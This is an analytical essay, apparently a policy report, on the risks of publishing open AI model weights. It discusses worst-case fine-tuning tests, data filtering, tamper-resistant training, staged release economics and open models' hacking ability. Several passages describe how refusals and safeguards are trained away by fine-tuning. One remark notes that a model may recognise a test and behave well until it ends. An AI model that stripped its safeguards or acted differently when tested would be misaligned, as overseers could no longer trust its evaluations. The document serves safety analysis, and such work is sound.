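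OpenAI compared the retrained model with its closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though mostly by small margins. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the retrained model matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points more than the DeepSeek model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

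Training for hacking achieved much less. After practising on 264 challenges, the model improved slightly on professional ones, by an amount that could have been due to chance, and it never surpassed o3. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking.

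Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but some of its choices made the comparison stricter. For example, it didn't retrain the rival open models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to them. Other choices made the test too easy, because the training data was fairly small, the tools were basic, and the hacking challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

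The margin of safety wasn't large, either. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level in biology, the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. But in July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that level. Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

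### Who else has published such a test

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss's reported any test in which the developer tampered with the model.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in 2026 by the American company Thinking Machines, describes a second test. The company fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge and skills in weapons and hacking. The altered models were comparable to open models that people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. But the company describes removing only the model's refusals, whereas OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss better at dangerous work.

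At least two developers have published a test of this kind, and others may have run one without saying so. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now commits the company to do as OpenAI did and train a model in the dangerous subjects before publishing its weights, to estimate the most the model could do. If Meta followed this rule for Muse Spark Open, the results belong in the evaluation report it promised after the weights were out.

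Zhang adds that developers often don't state their assumptions about the attacker, so readers can't tell whom a model is supposed to be safe from. He proposes that they specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin. OpenAI specified several of these. Time is the hardest to specify for open weights, because an attacker can keep working as long as a copy exists.

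### How unchanged weights become more dangerous

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much people can add to a model after its release. In August 2025, 13 months after Meta published Llama, the American company Nous Research released Hermes 4 405B, a version it had trained further. Hermes can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), reasoning raises its score from 11.4% to 81.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and from 39.4% to 70.6% on graduate-level science questions.

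Meta's own model may have scored higher than Hermes does in its direct mode, so these scores are not a before-and-after comparison for Meta's model. But developers learned to train models to reason at such length mostly after July 2024, so Meta's volunteers did not have a model that could do this. Meta's finding of "no significant uplift" applies to Llama as it was in 2024, and people can now download a much more capable descendant.

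The result also depends on who does the training. Another company built Cogito 405B from the same Llama, and it scored 40.8% on the AIME with reasoning. Testers as skilled as Cogito's developers would have found only half the capability that Hermes' developers did. A worst-case test therefore can't really set an upper limit on what a model can do, although developers often speak as if it could. OpenAI had some of the best people in the world at this work and probably came close to what was possible in 2025.

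A newer model may have less room for improvement. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic gains because gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the kind they were using, and none of the other methods they tried for improving its hacking added more than four points. But Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's 30-point gain on ExploitBench in about two months, using the same base model as GLM-5.2. It's hard to know before release whether a new model has as little room for improvement as gpt-oss seemed to, or as much as GLM-5.2 did.

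Under its framework, Meta rates a model's hacking risk as moderate or lower, and doesn't require harder tests, if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each. Suppose a model scores 50% in its best category, which leaves a safety margin of 25 points. If outsiders found ways to add ten points a year, the model would reach the threshold in two and a half years. If they added 30 points in two months, as Z.ai did on a different test, it would pass the threshold within those two months.

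Cheaper computing has a similar effect even if nobody changes the weights. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional hacking challenges. That many attempts would probably attract attention on a live system, but an attacker can make them unobserved when searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws. As the price of computing falls, more attackers can afford to do this.

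By the time people have improved an old model, better open models are often available, so the old one adds nothing. This is a fair reason not to worry much about Llama 3.1 405B today, but it holds only if other developers publish models at least as dangerous. If they all stopped at some level because going further was too risky, people would keep improving the models just below that level, and nobody could withdraw them.

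### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker can easily undo a model's refusal to discuss something it knows, but teaching the model something it never learned takes more work. Developers can therefore try to remove dangerous material from its training text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They built a filter with two stages:

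1. A program searched each document for specialised terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few to need further attention.
2. A small language model read the rest and removed those that were too close to the subject.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the main training text. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

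They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on harmless questions chosen to indicate knowledge of the field, and in one format they did no better than chance. Their general abilities didn't suffer noticeably.

The filtering also survived tampering. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on scientific text about the missing subject, and the models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, so a company that adapts such a model shouldn't undo the protection by accident.

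The attack used only 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the text used to train these models, and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text than paying for the computing. The collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. The difficulty of finding such text could well stop an amateur, but it would probably be less of an obstacle to a state weapons programme, which already employs people who know the subject.

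A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information in its prompt that was filtered out of its training data. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find the paper could read it without the model's help. But a novice might not understand it, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult texts. This ability also helps legitimate users such as virologists, who can supply the papers that the filter removed.

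Circuit breaking, a different safeguard applied after the main training, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material. It helped keep filtered models from answering questions about a text in the prompt. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

Removing only some of the material may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it did about as well. Scientific texts repeat one another, so a model that misses a fact in one text can often learn it from another. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a developer can't claim much credit for a filter without describing how thorough it was. Six of the ten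 developers in Casper and colleagues' survey mentioned curating data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences.

It's also unclear whether filtering works as well in much larger models, which learn more from each document and may work out some of what is missing. Thinking Machines is fairly hopeful about biology, where much of the knowledge is particular experimental findings that a model can't easily deduce. But in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, it still asks whether filtering reduces the help a model gives with dangerous work. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to multiple-choice questions, and nobody can be sure how those relate to what a person could do with the model.

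### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to protect a finished model through tamper-resistant training, which adjusts the weights to make it harder for later training to restore a dangerous ability. If this worked well, it would be more convenient than filtering, because developers could apply it to an existing model without retraining from scratch.

Built-in safeguards haven't worked well so far. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or even tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams test the same defences, the best last for several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that people can undo current methods in minutes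 with dozens of examples.

The usual explanation is that training applied at the end hides knowledge without removing it, so further training can bring it back much faster than it could teach the same knowledge to a model that never had it. If that is right, researchers might do better to build in safeguards during the main training, when the model acquires most of its knowledge.

Newer work gives little reason to expect a quick solution. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that published claims are hard to compare because researchers have tested their defences against different attacks and measured success in different ways. It offers a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open models. This should at least make it harder for a developer to choose an easy test, though attackers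 can still use methods outside the set.

Casper and colleagues surveyed ten popular model families, and none of the developers reported using tamper-resistant training. This is understandable, given how quickly people can undo it. A weak defence might also do harm if it led a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have kept on its own servers.

### A framework from a developer that publishes weights

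In November 2026, Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI tried to turn this research into rules for deciding when to release a model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that a developer must run a worst-case test with harmful fine-tuning before release, and should judge the model by what a well-resourced outsider could get from it. By that standard, an ability that would be acceptable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open one.

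The framework sorts models into three zones. A model is green, and can be published, if its risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody has removed its safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, such as a hosted trial period or access for approved researchers only. A red model stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, people other than the developer have to reduce the danger.

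Because tests go out of date, Tse and colleagues also tell developers to test again after a material change in a model's training, design, tools or form of release, rather than rely on an earlier result. This is good advice for the next model, but once people have downloaded a model, developers can do little with a new test except warn defenders.

It is encouraging that a company known for publishing very capable models has put its name to these rules. But the framework relies on a "holistic judgment" and sets no scores for sorting models into zones, so Z.ai could follow every step and still decide for itself that a model was green. The framework cites OpenAI's study of gpt-oss as its example of worst-case testing and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual access.

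### Which risks tests and safeguards cover

The case for publishing a model after careful tests is strongest when the danger depends on rare knowledge. It is much weaker for hacking, and for misuse that takes no special knowledge.

| Risk | What tests before release can show | What safeguards in the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | A good deal, though mostly through substitute questions | Filtering can remove specialised knowledge, but users can supply it again |
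| Hacking | A good deal, on practice targets | Very little so far, because the skill overlaps with ordinary programming |
| Scams, harassment and abusive material | That a retrained model will comply | Little: people can train away the refusals, and the tasks need no rare knowledge |
| Dangers that nobody has thought of | Nothing, except by luck | Nothing, except by luck |

Hacking ability is difficult to filter out because a model needs much the same ability to find and fix a security flaw as to exploit one. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the two. I would be surprised if it could do so fully, since a model that understood code well enough to repair it would still understand how it breaks.

 

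OpenAI's results support this. Hacking practice barely improved gpt-oss, because it mostly failed at managing time, using tools and persisting with a plan. Developers are working hard to improve these skills, since customers want models that can finish long tasks. Even if a developer left every hacking manual out of the training data, improving a model's general skills as an assistant could still make it better at hacking. In 2025, gpt-oss and o3 both failed in simulated networks when given no hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks in a different set of tests.

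Even a perfect filter for scientific knowledge would not stop a model from being used for scams or harassment. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. A model can learn to write a convincing letter from a desperate relative by training on ordinary letters.

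Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control of an AI system off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That omission seems hasty. A hosted model and an open one may be equally likely to act against their users' wishes, but OpenAI hosted its long-running model and so could pause it when it misbehaved. Thinking Machines had an outside group test Inkling for scheming and sabotage before release. Such tests are worth running, but a model that can recognise a test may behave well until the test ends, and by then its weights could be public.

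## When an irreversible release is worth making

No test can rule out a serious flaw in a model, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Very few people conclude from this that developers should never publish any weights, not even GPT-2's. Most accept that a developer gives up the ability to recall a model by publishing it, but they disagree about how much that ability is worth.

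### The value of waiting

Economists first valued this kind of loss when studying wild land. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but once it floods the valley, it can't restore it. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that, because of this asymmetry, a government that expects to learn more about the valley's value should be more reluctant to build than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

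The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for what a decision-maker gains by learning more before doing something irreversible. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain and waiting brings new information. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, it can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. A hosted trial therefore has no quasi-option value if it can't change the decision to publish the weights. Some of these results change when the decision-maker can take the action in stages, as OpenAI did by publishing the smaller versions of GPT-2 first.

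The theory doesn't always favour waiting, because withholding a model can also do irreversible harm. If Zuckerberg is right that a company with sole control of a superhuman system would be hard to dislodge, keeping the weights private also closes off some choices.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose a model will be useful for two equal periods. If the developer publishes the weights, people get a benefit *B* of 100 in each period. If it hosts the model, they get only a fraction *h* of that, here 0.6, because some need a private copy or one they can modify. With probability *p*, here 0.05, the model has a serious flaw that causes harm *L* once the weights are public.

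A developer that publishes at once can expect

2*B* − *pL* = 200 − 0.05*L*.

It could instead host the model for the first period, which reveals the flaw, if there is one, with probability *d*, here 0.5. If the developer finds a flaw, it keeps the model hosted. Otherwise it publishes in the second period. It can then expect

*hB* + *pd* × *hB* + (1 − *pd*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* = 60 + 1.5 + 97.5 − 0.025*L* = 159 − 0.025*L*.

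Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that waiting is better when

*pdL* > (1 − *h*)*B*(1 + *pd*).

The left side is the loss the developer can expect to prevent by waiting, and the right side is the benefit people can expect to give up. They lose 40 in the first period for certain, and there is a 2.5% chance that they lose another 40 in the second because the developer has found a flaw. Their expected loss is therefore 41, so waiting is better only if *L* is greater than 41 ÷ 0.025 = 1,640.

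A developer should therefore publish at once, even with a one-in-20 chance of a permanent flaw, as long as the flaw would do less damage than about 16 times the benefit the open model provides in one period. Llama 2's tendency to refuse harmless requests surely did much less damage than that, but serious help with a pandemic virus would do far more.

The threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions.

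| What changes | Loss above which waiting beats publishing at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,640 |
| Hosting provides 90% of the benefit instead of 60% | 410 |
| Hosting finds a tenth of flaws instead of half | 8,040 |
| A rival would cause the same loss anyway with probability 0.8 | 8,200 |

People who disagree about open weights often disagree about *h* without saying so. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes loses almost nothing when the weights stay private, but a hospital that can't send patient records to another company may get no use from the hosted model.

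The example also adds up benefits and losses to everyone. A company that publishes a model will bear only a small part of *L*, so its own threshold could be much higher than society's.

### When hosting finds few flaws

If the hosted period finds only a tenth of serious flaws, the threshold rises to 8,040. This is a problem for supporters of staged release, because a tenth may be more accurate than half for deliberate misuse. A hosted service reveals little about what people will do once they can retrain the model.

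But the higher threshold doesn't mean that publishing is safe. The developer can also keep the model hosted for both periods, which yields 120 however large *L* is. If *L* is 5,000, publishing at once is worth −50 and publishing after the weak trial is worth about −65, so permanent hosting is far better than either. When a trial can't find the flaw, the developer has to use what it already knows to decide whether to publish, and a delay mostly postpones the benefits.

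In this example, publishing at once is best if *L* is below 1,600, and permanent hosting is best above that. Even the better trial, which finds half the flaws, is never the best choice, because it uses up half of the model's useful life. If the model stayed useful for ten periods, the same trial would be best for any loss between 1,960 and 14,040.

As a rough rule, a hosted trial is worth considering only if the share of serious flaws it finds is larger than the share of the model's useful life it takes up. Z.ai hosted GLM-5.3 for two weeks. If the model is useful for a year, the trial needed to be able to find only about 4% of serious flaws to be the best choice for some size of loss, and it isn't clear that it met even that threshold. Meta hosted Muse Spark for six months. If that model is useful for two years, the threshold is about 26%.

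### When a rival would publish anyway

Suppose instead that hosting reveals half the flaws, but a rival's release would cause the same loss with probability 0.8 even if this developer held back. The marginal risk of release, which is the loss that withholding the model would prevent, is then only a fifth of the expected loss. The threshold is five times as high, at 1,640 ÷ 0.2 = 8,200.

A rival affects the decision more than a weak trial does, because it also weakens the case for permanent hosting. If the loss is 5,000 and the developer counts only the harm it could have prevented, publishing at once is worth 200 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 150. Permanent hosting is still worth 120, so the developer should now publish.

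The calculation depends on the rival causing the same loss. That is plausible for a general ability such as hacking, which any strong model may have, but much less so for a fault like the flattery in GPT-4o, which came from one company's training choices. If two models have different faults, the second release adds to the harm from the first.

It can also lead everyone to a bad result even when each developer calculates correctly. Suppose two developers' models share a flaw that could cause a loss of 5,000, and each developer thinks the other will probably publish. By waiting, each expects to prevent only 0.025 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 25 in losses and to give up 41 in benefits, so both publish. If they had agreed to wait and shared what they found, they could have expected to prevent a loss of 125 and give up 82 in benefits between them.

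*China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, by Hall, quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argues that limits on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Hedlin goes further and argues that the United States would make matters worse by leaving open models to China. He wants the American government to commit tens of billions of dollars to paying developers for open models that meet set standards for safety and performance.

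Withholding a model's weights matters less when a rival has already released a comparable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares releases on a general index of ability. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which scored 323, on 1 December 2026. Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, four weeks earlier. Withholding Ergo would have done very little to keep that level of general ability from people who would misuse it. Moonshot had more influence than Amazon over when people could download a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

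### How far open models trail closed ones

For hacking, there is fairly good evidence of how soon a rival is likely to appear. AISI based its July 2026 estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap on two kinds of test. The lower figure comes from GLM-5.2's results on 70 short tasks. The higher figure comes from a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the network as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

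The US government reached a similar answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking ability and GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability. Public tests may understate the gap between open and closed models, though, because developers can tune models to them. On a widely used public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 42% and 61%.

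A better open model, Kimi K3, was available a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a real attack would be harder.

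The agencies published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and Moonshot still published the model. An outside assessment can evidently come in time to inform a decision, at least when the assessment is short and the developer has announced a release date.

In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April. By autumn, open models had come close. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165, which puts it six to seven months behind. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported similar results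 for the two models in three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot had published the newer Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July. Raschka's figures for general ability don't show it steadily shrinking either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed model when Meta released it in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Open models were already close to the frontier when Llama 3.1 came out, but frontier models were much less dangerous then. Raschka notes that closed developers may have had stronger private models all along, so these figures measure how far open models were behind the closed models the public could use.

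Open models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of these, but an attacker with many targets could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### What people did with the months

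The gap helps defenders only if they use it. The organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had a head start of almost five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and they found thousands of vulnerabilities. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the fix and users have to install it.

Companies did speed up their patching. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. These numbers are impressive, but they also suggest how many vulnerabilities attackers could have found.

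Fixing a flaw can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code some time before users receive the update. Anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who don't have it yet. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks that needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who once had weeks to distribute an update may now have much less time.

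Attackers were slow to use open models. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But Jason Baker, a security consultant who had followed those discussions, thought much of the AI-written malware then in use wasn't very good and most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at scale. In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, added that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

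By late November that had changed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software originally written for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so that model may have contributed. However, the NCSC didn't say how many attacks used open models and how many used the resellers' hosted models. Attackers would still have had the hosted models if open weights had been banned.

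The NCSC also said that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. Most of the victims could in principle have protected themselves with ordinary precautions, so more time would have helped those who used it. But officials did not publicly describe the rise that began in September until late November. If society needs two or three months to notice a new threat, a gap of four to seven months leaves only a few months to respond.

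### What a short gap means for one developer

Supporters of open release can argue from these figures that one company's restraint matters less than it used to. If another developer will publish an equivalent model within months, a company that withholds its own gives up the benefits of openness and prevents little harm. AISI concludes instead that defenders have only a short time to prepare before anyone can get the same abilities without safeguards. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, likewise expects the balance between attack and defence to change as the gap narrows between models that someone controls and models that nobody controls.

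Both readings are correct, and one calculation can combine them. Suppose a rival is certain to publish an equally dangerous model once the gap has passed, and defenders meanwhile halve the possible loss every year. With a four-month gap, a developer that holds back until then reduces the loss by 1 − 0.5^(4/12), or about 21%. With a seven-month gap, the reduction is about 33%. Restraint is worth less when the gap is short, but it has some value even when the rival is certain to publish. The four-month reduction is about the same as in the earlier example, where the developer withheld the model entirely and the rival had an 80% chance of causing the same loss.

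The halving rate matters as much as the gap. Defenders can repair a lot of software in four months, but if Amodei is right that a defence against a new pandemic virus would take years, they would achieve almost nothing against one in that time. A developer could then prevent the loss only if its rivals held back as well.

How long defenders have to prepare depends mainly on when the first developer publishes a given ability, so the releases most worth delaying are those that would set a new high for open models. By this reasoning, Moonshot had more cause to hesitate in November 2026 than Amazon did in December. Moonshot did hesitate to some extent. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how it measured the model's ability to write working attack code and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, so much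 of the ability remained, and others may be able to restore some of what was removed with further training. But Moonshot limited its model without any law requiring it to, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that rivals will publish whatever they have.

An agreement could lower the 0.8 in the example further. Hedlin thinks the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both published advanced open models, because their commitments would then be comparable. He may be underestimating how hard it would be to verify compliance. Still, if a developer could be confident that its main rivals would wait, and the 0.8 became 0.2, the threshold would fall from 8,200 to 2,050, and waiting would be the better choice for many more models.
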